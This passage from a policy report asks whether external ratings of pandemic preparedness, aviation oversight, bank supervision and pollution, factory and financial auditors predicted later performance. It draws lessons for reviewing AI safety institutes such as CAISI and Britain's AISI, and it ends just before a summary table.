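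CAISI's size may be part of the reason. Its budget this year is roughly 0.1% of the Commerce Department's $11 billion, and an auditor looking for waste will usually find more elsewhere. Britain's AISI has a similar but smaller problem. Its yearly budget is about 2% of the £3.1 billion that its parent department's core spent in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025). That overview also shows that the same director general was responsible for AISI and for "AI opportunities". Anyone assessing AISI's independence should examine this overlap, because it gave the official in charge of the testers a reason to want AI adopted quickly.

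Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates AISI and five other arrangements for governing AI on six criteria taken from political theory, such as accountability and resilience, using four grades from "strong" to "failing". The criteria cover how the arrangements are designed, for example whether anyone outside has the authority to halt a system. They don't measure how well AISI's staff test models. Rost also devised the criteria and is the only rater, and he acknowledges that another analyst could grade borderline cases differently.

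A joint review would cover more than any of these could alone. A national audit office could lead it, because it can demand the institute's records and publish without the minister's approval. The office could borrow testers from two or three foreign institutes, preferably in countries the institute won't be reviewing soon, to run a seeded-fault test. They could plant the faults in open-weight models, so they wouldn't need to see classified work. A parliamentary committee could then question the minister about the results in public.

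In the United States, lawmakers could start one part of this without a new law. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General considers requests from Congress when it plans its work, so the House committee that approved the bill on CAISI's budget could ask it to review how the centre uses the money.

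## Did early ratings of national regulators predict how they later performed?

A joint review of an AI safety institute would produce grades, and a minister would want to know whether good grades predict good work. Nobody has graded AI institutes for long enough to find out. But outside assessors have rated countries' health, aviation and banking systems for years, and researchers have compared some of those ratings with what happened next.

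Studies that test these ratings usually report the result as a correlation, a number between −1 and +1. If a rating measures how ready a country is for a pandemic, its correlation with deaths should be negative, because higher scores should go with fewer deaths. A correlation near 0 means the scores are almost no help in predicting deaths, and a positive one means countries with better scores tended to have more deaths.

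### Two ratings of readiness for a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, around when the COVID-19 virus began to spread. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Like the AI index of 24 countries, it relies on public documents. Its assessors answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries and scored each country from 0 to 100. The questions cover six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, treating patients, keeping international commitments, and the "risk environment", which includes how effective the government is and whether people trust it. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

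The World Health Organization's (WHO) Joint External Evaluation is closer to an inspection. A country volunteers, assesses itself and has outside experts check the result. It gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of 49 indicators, in areas such as laboratories and emergency planning. The WHO wanted countries to use the scores to track their own progress, not to compare themselves with their neighbours, but politicians and researchers have compared them anyway.

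Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared both ratings with what happened in the first months of the pandemic. The ratings agreed closely with each other (correlation 0.82), but neither was much use as a forecast. Their correlations with COVID-19 deaths per million people were +0.31 and +0.37, so countries with better scores tended to have somewhat more deaths. That link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other differences between countries, especially age. Each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate.

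In a comparison of 26 countries, those that the index classed as most prepared reported their first COVID-19 case a median of 26 days after the end of December 2019, and the least prepared took 27 days. The risk that infected travellers would arrive from China explained most of the variation, and the index scores explained little more.

The comparison of detection times is weak evidence against the ratings, because only two of the 26 countries were in the least prepared class. Countries that missed their first cases altogether aren't among the 26, although a detection score should predict exactly that failure. The study also counted only early deaths, up to 1 July 2020.

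### The same scores at four dates

Goldschmidt's *The Global Health Security Index* (2022) repeated the comparison at later dates for 20 European countries with broadly similar age structures and fairly reliable data. The correlation between scores and deaths changed completely over time, even though the scores stayed the same.

| Date | Correlation between the 2019 score and COVID-19 deaths per head |
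|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

A researcher could have concluded in July 2020 that preparation was useless or even harmful, but the opposite a year later. Each figure is rough because it is based on only 20 countries. The 95% confidence interval runs from about +0.10 to +0.78 for July 2020 and from about −0.80 to −0.14 for July 2021. But the two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change.

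The main reason is probably that the virus didn't reach every country at the same time or with the same force. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. Bulgaria also had the lowest score of the 20. Outside Europe, early commentators praised Vietnam for doing so well despite a score of only 49. Its daily cases stayed mostly in single digits until April 2021, but passed 13,000 that September.

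An AI institute's clean record could likewise mean only that no very dangerous model has reached it yet.

The index did better in Goldschmidt's later results, but national income per head, a much simpler measure, did just as well. By July 2021, the index score had a correlation of −0.69 with excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years), compared with −0.71 for income per head. A WHO ranking of health systems from 2000 also did about as well as the new index at predicting the share of known patients who died. The index took more than two years to prepare, and for these 20 countries it forecast deaths no better than figures that were already available.

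### Missing deaths and older populations

Another reason for the early results is that well-prepared countries count their dead more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared the deaths that countries reported up to the end of 2021 with estimates of the true number. High-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If two countries each lost 200 people per 100,000 and reported deaths at these rates, the first would report about 150 and the second 18, so the first would appear to have done about eight times worse.

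Incident counts can make a careful AI institute look worse than a careless one for the same reason.

The researchers then corrected for missing deaths, age and national income. A score 10% higher, such as 55 instead of 50, was associated with an age-adjusted death rate about 16% lower 100 days into a country's outbreak. After 300 days the rate was about 10% lower, a difference that is barely distinguishable statistically from zero.

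An earlier study with the same lead author, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), covered 183 countries and all of 2020 and 2021. It used excess deaths, which count people who died without being tested. It divided each country's excess deaths by the number the country would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age. A ratio of 1 means the country did as badly as the United States, allowing for age, and a ratio of 2 means twice as badly.

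The correction can reverse the ranking of two countries. In this invented example, each country has 10 million people, and the American death rate is 50 per 100,000 for people under 65 and 1,500 per 100,000 for people 65 and over.

| | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 or over | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Expected deaths at American rates | 34,000 | 12,250 |
| Actual excess deaths | 34,000 | 24,500 |
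| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 340 | 245 |
| Ratio | 1 | 2 |

The younger country lost fewer people per head, but twice as many as its age structure would lead one to expect.

The correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before correcting for age and −0.39 after. The negative correlation remained after adjusting for national income. Each additional 5 points on the index was associated with an excess-death ratio about 0.2 lower, compared with a world average of 1.8.

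This is the best evidence that the index predicted something, but it depends on which estimate of excess deaths one uses. The researchers used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. With estimates from the WHO or The Economist, the link between the total score and deaths disappeared. The researchers point out that those two sources rely more on reported deaths, and so may repeat the undercounting. That is plausible, but nobody can check which estimate is right because many countries never recorded all their deaths.

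The main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after the pandemic had begun and so wasn't really a forecast. But the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. According to the GHS Index website, the researchers included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index. They had an interest in results that favored the index, though they published the two estimates that went against it.

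Geography also complicates the comparison. Among 142 countries and territories that aren't islands, 10 extra points on the index went with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. Islands averaged 59 deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, whatever their scores. Islands can close their borders more easily, and that counted for little in the index.

### Was the index only measuring wealth?

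Rich countries tend to have both higher scores and better hospitals, so the index might predict deaths only because it separates rich countries from poorer ones. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, using 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and, in most years, no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the index describes a country's general capacity better than it predicts deaths among countries of similar wealth.

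This conflicts with the 2023 study, where the link remained after an adjustment for income. The small number of countries may explain part of the disagreement. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each and narrows the range of scores within each group, so even a useful rating could fail to show a significant result. The 59 countries were also richer than average, because poorer ones often lack complete death records. Jang and colleagues have therefore shown that wealth explains much of the overall pattern, but not that the scores add nothing beyond wealth.

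Budget is probably the closest equivalent of national income for AI institutes. Britain's AISI has far more money than the American centre, so nearly any rating that graded AISI higher would match a later difference in performance. To show that the rating added information beyond budget, an assessor would have to compare institutes with similar budgets, and there may be too few of them.

### Familiar diseases and new ones

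The ratings seem to track deaths from ordinary communicable diseases better than deaths from COVID-19. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) compared the WHO's scores for 91 countries with both. Countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, even after the researchers adjusted for age, wealth, access to health care and other differences. But higher scores were associated with more COVID-19 deaths three months into the pandemic, and there was no clear relationship after six or twelve months.

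*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found much the same pattern in 96 countries. Higher scores went with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia and with less malaria, but they didn't predict new HIV infections or the share of known COVID-19 patients who died. Before the pandemic, each 10-point rise in the Global Health Security Index score also went with a 4.8% fall in the proportion of deaths caused by communicable diseases, according to PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre.

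These results are weaker evidence of prediction than they first appear, because the ratings and the outcomes come from about the same time. Lee and colleagues compared evaluations from 2016 to 2019 with influenza deaths in 2018, so some countries were evaluated after the deaths the ratings were supposed to predict. A country that controls influenza well will probably get a good score for it. The results therefore suggest that the score measures something real, but they don't show that it predicts later performance.

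Jain and colleagues give several reasons why a pandemic is different. Doctors already have tests, and often vaccines, for familiar diseases. For COVID-19, countries had to build up testing quickly, but the evaluation mostly recorded whether a laboratory system existed, not how fast it could grow. In April 2020 the United States had done nearly 4 million tests, while Nigeria, with almost two thirds as many people, had done nearly 7,000. Political leaders also made many of the decisions that public health officials would make in a small outbreak.

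An AI institute's score could have the same limit. An institute that reliably finds known types of jailbreak may get an excellent score and still respond badly to a danger nobody has tested for, or to three dangerous models in one week. An assessor could learn more about how the institute would respond from a surprise test with an unfamiliar fault than from its routine record.

### Were the health ratings meant to forecast?

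Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics had judged the ratings by the wrong standard. The WHO's tools are meant to hold countries to their obligations and to find gaps that money and training can fill. A laboratory may be necessary for a good response but not sufficient. They also object to measuring a country's success by one number on one date. A death count leaves out economic damage and differences between social groups, and a country that did badly before vaccines arrived might do well afterwards.

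Stoto and colleagues think the biggest omission was political leadership and trust. A government can have every laboratory on the list and still fail to use them, or give advice that nobody believes. But countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders, so the researchers accept that a tool built for accountability will leave leadership out.

That explanation fits the WHO's evaluation better than the Global Health Security Index, which does score government effectiveness and public confidence in government. In the index's total, however, strong scores in some categories made up for weak ones in others. The United States ranked first overall despite ranking only 30th of 57 high-income countries on the risk environment. After adjusting for age, 40 of the 57 had lower excess deaths than the United States.

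The defence is partly convincing, because a checklist can reveal gaps even if it forecasts nothing. But someone still has to show that filling the gaps helps. To test whether laboratories are necessary, researchers could look for countries that lacked them and still had few deaths after the virus had spread widely. Vietnam would have looked like such a country in 2020, but much less so by late 2021.

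Goldschmidt is more pessimistic about forecasting. A score would have to predict both what a government can do and what it will do, which he calls "a seemingly quixotic quest".

### Aviation audits and accidents

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, has audited the safety oversight of 187 countries since 1999. Its auditors look at eight "critical elements". The table gives the average score for each across the 159 countries in ICAO's comparison.

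| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An aviation law that gives inspectors access | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Detailed operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualification and training of technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Checks before issuing a licence or certificate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
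| 7. Continued inspection of those who hold one | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolving the safety problems that inspectors find | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The score, called "effective implementation", is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of questions that apply to the country. The 2020 edition had 790 questions. If 700 apply to a country and 480 answers are satisfactory, it scores 69%, about the same as the average of 68.67% at the end of 2024. Every question has equal weight, so a missing procedure for amending regulations can lower the score as much as a failure to deal with a dangerous airline. ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that affect operational safety most.

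Over ten years, the first five elements, which cover what a country has in place, improved by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The last three, which cover what it does, improved by an average of 3.7 points. The element on resolving safety problems improved least and was still the lowest in 2024, at 57.14%.

The same gap is starker in the regional averages. West and Central Africa scored 83% for aviation law and 36% for resolving safety problems, while Europe and the North Atlantic scored 85% and 70%. Someone who read only the laws would think the two regions had nearly the same quality of oversight.

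ICAO classes the overall score as "Predictive or Leading" in its online catalogue of indicators, on the grounds that compliance with its standards is the key to safe aviation. That is a reason to expect a link between the score and accidents, but it isn't evidence of one. *Monitoring Safety* (Werfelman, 2012) quotes an ICAO report that found a correlation between the scores and accident rates, but doesn't give its size.

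The regional figures are consistent with such a correlation. Africa had 16.8 accidents per million departures in 2010, against a world average of 4.0, and its two ICAO regions had by far the lowest scores for resolving safety problems in 2014. But African airlines and governments also had less money. A richer country can more easily afford newer aircraft, better airports and well-paid inspectors, so it could have a higher score and fewer accidents even if the audits measured nothing that affects safety. Comparing countries with similar incomes and fleets would help separate these explanations.

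ICAO's more recent analysis compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number projected by applying the lowest annual accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic. After the audits began in 1999, the actual number fell well below the projected one. ICAO partly credits the audits, along with better technology and other safety measures.

The comparison can't show how much of the improvement the audits caused. The projection assumes that without them, aviation would never have been safer than in its best year before 2000, although manufacturers were improving aircraft throughout the period. It also combines all countries, so it doesn't show whether countries with high scores had fewer accidents than those with low scores.

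### Why accidents are a difficult test

Even a good study of aviation would need data from many countries over many years. At the 2010 world accident rate, a country with 50,000 departures a year would average one accident every five years, so a few years without one would be weak evidence about its oversight.

A region's safety ranking also depends on whether all accidents are counted or only fatal ones. In 2010 Asia had the lowest accident rate of any region, with 3.1 per million departures compared with Europe's 3.3. But nine of Asia's 24 accidents were fatal, compared with two of Europe's 24. Based on the regions' shares of world traffic, Asia had about 1.2 fatal accidents per million departures, about four times Europe's rate of 0.3. However, a single year with so few fatal accidents proves little about either region.

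Fatal accidents are rarer than less serious ones but harder to overlook. Accident investigation was the weakest of the eight areas that ICAO audits, at 56%, so some countries may miss or misclassify less serious accidents. Countries with weak oversight could appear safer than they are, just as countries with weak health systems appeared to have few COVID-19 deaths.

Scores can change a lot between audits. Of 89 repeat audits, 50 raised the country's score, by an average of 21 points, and 39 lowered it, by an average of 15. ICAO sees the overall gain of about 5 points as a sign that auditing works. But if a country's score often moves by 15 or 20 points, an old audit is a poor guide to its present oversight, whether the changes are real or come partly from the auditors and the questions. AI institutes change faster than aviation authorities, as when two American directors left within a few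 months, so an institute's rating could be out of date within a year.

### Bank supervision

The Basel Core Principles are the standards for supervising banks, first published in 1997 by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess how well countries comply with them.

In *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2010), the economists Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache tested whether banks were safer in countries that complied more closely with the principles. They used data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries and measured each bank's safety by its Z-score, which is how far its profits would have to fall, relative to how much they usually vary, before losses wiped out its capital. Suppose a bank earns 1% a year on its assets, has capital worth 9% of them, and its return typically varies by 2 percentage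 points. Its Z-score is (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5, so only a very unusual year would wipe out its capital.

Neither total compliance nor compliance with any group of principles had a robust link with the Z-scores. The two economists also found no link with the risk to a country's whole banking system.

Their earlier study with Thierry Tressel, *Banking on the Principles* (2008), found that banks were sounder in countries that complied with the principles on information, which require banks to report accurate financial data to supervisors and the public. It measured soundness mainly by the financial strength ratings of the agency Moody's, but the result was similar with Z-scores. The switch to Z-scores therefore can't fully explain why the later study found no link. The later study's larger and more varied set of banks may be part of the reason.

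The Z-score relies on a bank's past profits, which can look steady for years while the bank takes risks that haven't yet gone wrong. A supervisor who stopped such a bank from growing might reduce the danger without improving its Z-score. The 2010 result is therefore good evidence that compliance wasn't associated with steadier, better-capitalised banks, but weaker evidence about how those banks would cope with a crisis.

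### Parts that predicted better than totals

Adding up many items in one rating can hide the useful ones. Suppose a rating has ten items that have equal weight and vary independently. One has a correlation of −0.6 with later failures, and the other nine have none. The total's correlation with failures is only −0.6 ÷ √10, or about −0.2. An assessor who saw only the total would probably dismiss the rating, even though one item predicted failures well.

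In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, the parts of the Global Health Security Index differed in how they correlated with age-adjusted excess deaths, as the table shows.

| Part of the index | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness of government (one item within the risk environment) | −0.60 |
| Risk environment | −0.59 |
| Total score | −0.39 |
| Response | −0.34 |
| Prevention | −0.32 |
| Health system | −0.29 |
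| Detection | −0.26 |
| International commitments | −0.22 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |
| External evaluations of human and animal health systems | +0.17 |

The risk environment was also the only category still associated with fewer deaths when the researchers used the WHO's or The Economist's estimates. The external evaluations were slightly associated with more deaths, but this association disappeared when the researchers adjusted for income.

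These figures don't prove that drills and emergency centres are useless. The researchers tested 57 measures, so a few would stand out by chance, and they tested each one separately even though many rise and fall together. The item on exercises could also reflect whether a country held one at all, which is weak evidence that anyone learned from it. When Jang and colleagues put all six categories into one analysis of 2021, only early detection and the risk environment were significantly linked to fewer deaths.

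The strongest predictor was therefore something a health ministry can't build by itself. An AI institute likewise depends on others to act on its warnings, and a rating of its testers alone would leave this out. Assessors could grade the government's response separately, based on how many days the government took to answer the institute's last few serious warnings and what it did about them.

Assessors could also avoid the disputes over COVID-19 by choosing the test before they know the result. An assessor who rates several AI institutes in 2027 could state then what the rating should predict, such as the share of planted faults each institute finds in 2029, and what result would count as a failure. The assessor should also make a second forecast from each institute's budget alone. If budgets predict the 2029 results just as well, governments could save the cost of the rating.

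## What separated reliable from unreliable auditors in other industries?

It is hard to judge a regulator by a country's deaths or accidents, because so many other things affect them. An individual auditor's report is easier to check, because a second team can measure the same thing and compare the results. The best evidence of this kind comes from a trial with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

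### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced a system that required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit to the state regulator every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

The system had several of the safeguards that AI laws now contain or that reformers want. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated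 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements for what they were paid.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements without warning. For particles from boiler chimneys, 93% of the auditors' readings were within the legal limit, but only 41% of the engineers' were. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

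A passing report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant met the particle limit. Across all plants, 41% met the limit and 93% received a passing report, so at most 44% of the plants that passed had met it (41 ÷ 93).

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, which differed from the old ones in four ways:

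- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

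The table compares the two groups at the end of the second year, across all the pollutants.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones. Rating the firms alone would also have been misleading, since the same firm could be fairly honest about one plant and not about another.

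Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The average is also sensitive to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

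An accurate report put the dirtiest plants at the most risk. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. An accurate AI audit may have less effect in Illinois, where the authorities have no routine right to an unredacted copy.

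### Which of the four changes mattered?

We can't tell from the trial which change mattered, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. Auditors could keep the extra pay without doing better work if nobody repeated their measurements. If plants still chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win clients. And an assigned auditor who was paid too little couldn't afford to take the measurements.

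Two findings offer clues about the separate effects. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after falling throughout the first year. Reported pollution at the other plants stayed flat. The accuracy pay is the most likely explanation, though something else could have changed at the same time. There were also tentative signs that auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after the engineers had recently checked one of their plants, so the risk of a check may help by itself.

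The trial lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Who pays, and who does the audit

Clothing brands and other large buyers send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check safety, pay and working hours. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the team had been to that supplier before, had less experience or training, or consisted only of men. An earlier account of the research, *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that auditors with more training in auditing found more violations than their colleagues, but those with more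 general education did not.

These findings are correlations, because nobody assigned the auditors at random or went back to count the violations they missed. A team that returns to a factory might report fewer problems because it has become friendly with the managers, or because the managers fixed what it found the first time. Buyers may pay for audits mainly at factories they already distrust. Statistical adjustments can correct only for differences that somebody recorded.

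Credit ratings allow a better comparison, since two agencies often rate the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams at one agency that had judged the same complex mortgage-type securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades.

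Disagreement within a firm can therefore be an early warning. An AI auditor could ask a second team, which has no contact with the client, to write its own conclusion before seeing the first team's, and then record how much the two conclusions differed.

### Do inspections of financial auditors predict anything?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the proposed "auditor of auditors", inspects some of the audits of American listed companies. It calls an audit deficient if the auditor didn't gather enough evidence for its opinion, even if the accounts are correct. The usual sign that accounts were wrong is a restatement, in which a company corrects figures it has already published.

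Restatements and deficient audits tend to go together. *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality* (Aobdia, 2019) compared fifteen academic measures of audit quality with the results of PCAOB inspections and audit firms' own internal inspections. Only three measures were linked to the results of both kinds of inspection: whether the company later restated its accounts, whether it reported a profit just above zero, and the size of the audit fee.

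In a conference paper on the same question, Aobdia found that the publicly available measures, taken together, predicted the PCAOB inspectors' findings poorly. One measure was whether the auditor had warned that the client might go out of business. Audits with such warnings had more deficiencies, although researchers had treated the warnings as a sign of a strict auditor.

PCAOB inspections raise many false alarms when used to predict restatements. NACD, an association of company directors, cites an audit industry body's count of 4,668 inspected audits from 2009 to 2022. The PCAOB found 1,451 of them (31%) deficient, but only 37 of all the inspected audits led to a major restatement. Even if all 37 were among the deficient audits, 97% of the deficient audits didn't lead to one.

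The PCAOB's chair described a deficiency rate of 46% in audit inspections as "unacceptably high", but the industry's defenders conclude that audits are much better than the inspections suggest. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) found that major restatements have been rare since 2007, well below a commonly used benchmark of 5%, and that the losses around their disclosure average about 0.025% of the stock market's value a year.

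Most published accounts can be correct even if auditors miss many errors. Suppose 2% of companies prepare accounts with a serious error, and auditors catch only half of these errors. The published accounts would still be correct 99% of the time. The restatement rate depends on how honest and careful companies are as well as on the auditors, and it counts only errors that someone eventually discovered.

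Other studies also link restatements to bad audits. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2020), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, collected the failings alleged against auditors in 141 enforcement releases and 153 shareholder lawsuits. Of all the measures they tried, only restatements consistently predicted all six of the most common allegations. But restatements often prompt regulators and lawyers to investigate, so the link may partly reflect which audits they chose to investigate.

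Inspections also seem to make accounts more credible. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) compared companies that came under PCAOB oversight at different times, and found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once oversight had begun. That is good evidence that investors' trust increased, but it can increase even if auditors haven't improved.

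Auditors also work harder when they expect an inspection. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that large firms' internal inspections were often predictable, and that staff put extra effort into the audits their firm would inspect. This made a good rating more likely. The clients' accounts also improved somewhat that year, so the inspections did some good, but the ratings probably made the firms' other audits look better than they were.

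In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted rules that would have required audit firms to report figures like the process indicators proposed for AI institutes. According to PrimeGlobal's *Regulatory rollbacks in US auditing*, the figures covered partners' and managers' involvement in audits, workload, training hours and staff retention. Investor advocates had wanted such data for years. The rules needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, but the PCAOB withdrew them in February 2025 (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting*, 2025).

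The main accountants' association had warned of unintended consequences and called the decision to withdraw the rules "the right one", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*. Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* says a revised version is unlikely to appear within four years. The withdrawal also deprived researchers of a good chance to test whether overworked or inexperienced teams produce worse audits. With data on thousands of audits a year, they could have learned more than anyone will be able to learn from AI auditing for decades.

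### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from Vale's iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed, and the mud killed 270 people. Vale's *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine* states that the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable in June 2018 and again that September.

TÜV SÜD's audit gave reasons to doubt the dam's stability. Engineers express stability as a safety factor, the dam's strength divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor below 1 should fail. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports that TÜV SÜD calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly flows like a liquid. If the dam's true strength was just over 8% lower than estimated, it had no margin. The calculation also relied on water pressure measurements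 that the summary calls unreliable, and none of the instruments that track movement inside the dam were correctly installed.

Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the audit still passed the dam as meeting the legal minimum, while noting cracks in its drainage channels and recommending better monitoring. Only people who read the whole document, rather than just the declaration, could have seen how weakly supported the conclusion was.

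The other signs were visible mainly to insiders. In May 2018 a TÜV SÜD employee wrote in an email that "everything points that it won't pass" (Fox News, 2019). Fox News also reported that Vale had dismissed two audit firms that refused to certify the dam. Brazilian prosecutors alleged that Vale executives told a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign or risk losing the contract (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale, German auditing firm*). The SEC accused Vale of removing auditors who obstructed it and hiding information from other auditors. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations (NYU SEED, *SEC v. Vale S.A.*).

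TÜV SÜD denies responsibility. Its lawyers told a Munich court that drilling and blasting on the day of the collapse had probably caused it, AP (2021) reported, and TÜV SÜD (2019) maintains that its declaration described the dam's condition at the time. A criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees began in Brazil in February 2026, according to ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), and the Munich court was still examining the company's liability in May.

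The most useful early sign was probably the dismissal of auditors who had refused to certify the dam, because a regulator can ask about that without knowing any engineering. American listed companies must disclose when they change auditors and whether they disagreed with the old one. A law could require the same of AI developers and let the departing auditor give its own account.

### The PIP breast implants

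The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD, certified PIP's quality system under EU rules. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. According to a 2017 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

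PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits, so the auditors saw a factory that appeared to follow its documented procedures. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased, and a French court convicted PIP's founder in 2013.

The Court of Justice held that EU law at the time didn't generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. National courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent. Germany's highest civil court dismissed a patient's claim in 2017, while an appeal court in Paris found against the company in 2021. TÜV Rheinland says PIP deceived it.

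Comparing PIP's implant sales with its invoices for approved gel might have exposed the fraud years earlier, because a company that sells 10,000 implants has to buy enough gel to fill them. Compute accounting, which AAL-3 audits would require, is the same kind of check for an AI developer's training runs. The EU has since required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits, but a certifier could make one and still look only at the paperwork.

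Both cases are famous because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often the same signs appear when nothing goes wrong. Companies change auditors over price, and most factories that know the date of an inspection have nothing to hide. The signs justify a closer look at an audit but are weak grounds for rejecting it.

### What carries over to AI audits

The table lists the possible predictors, starting with those that have the strongest evidence behind them.

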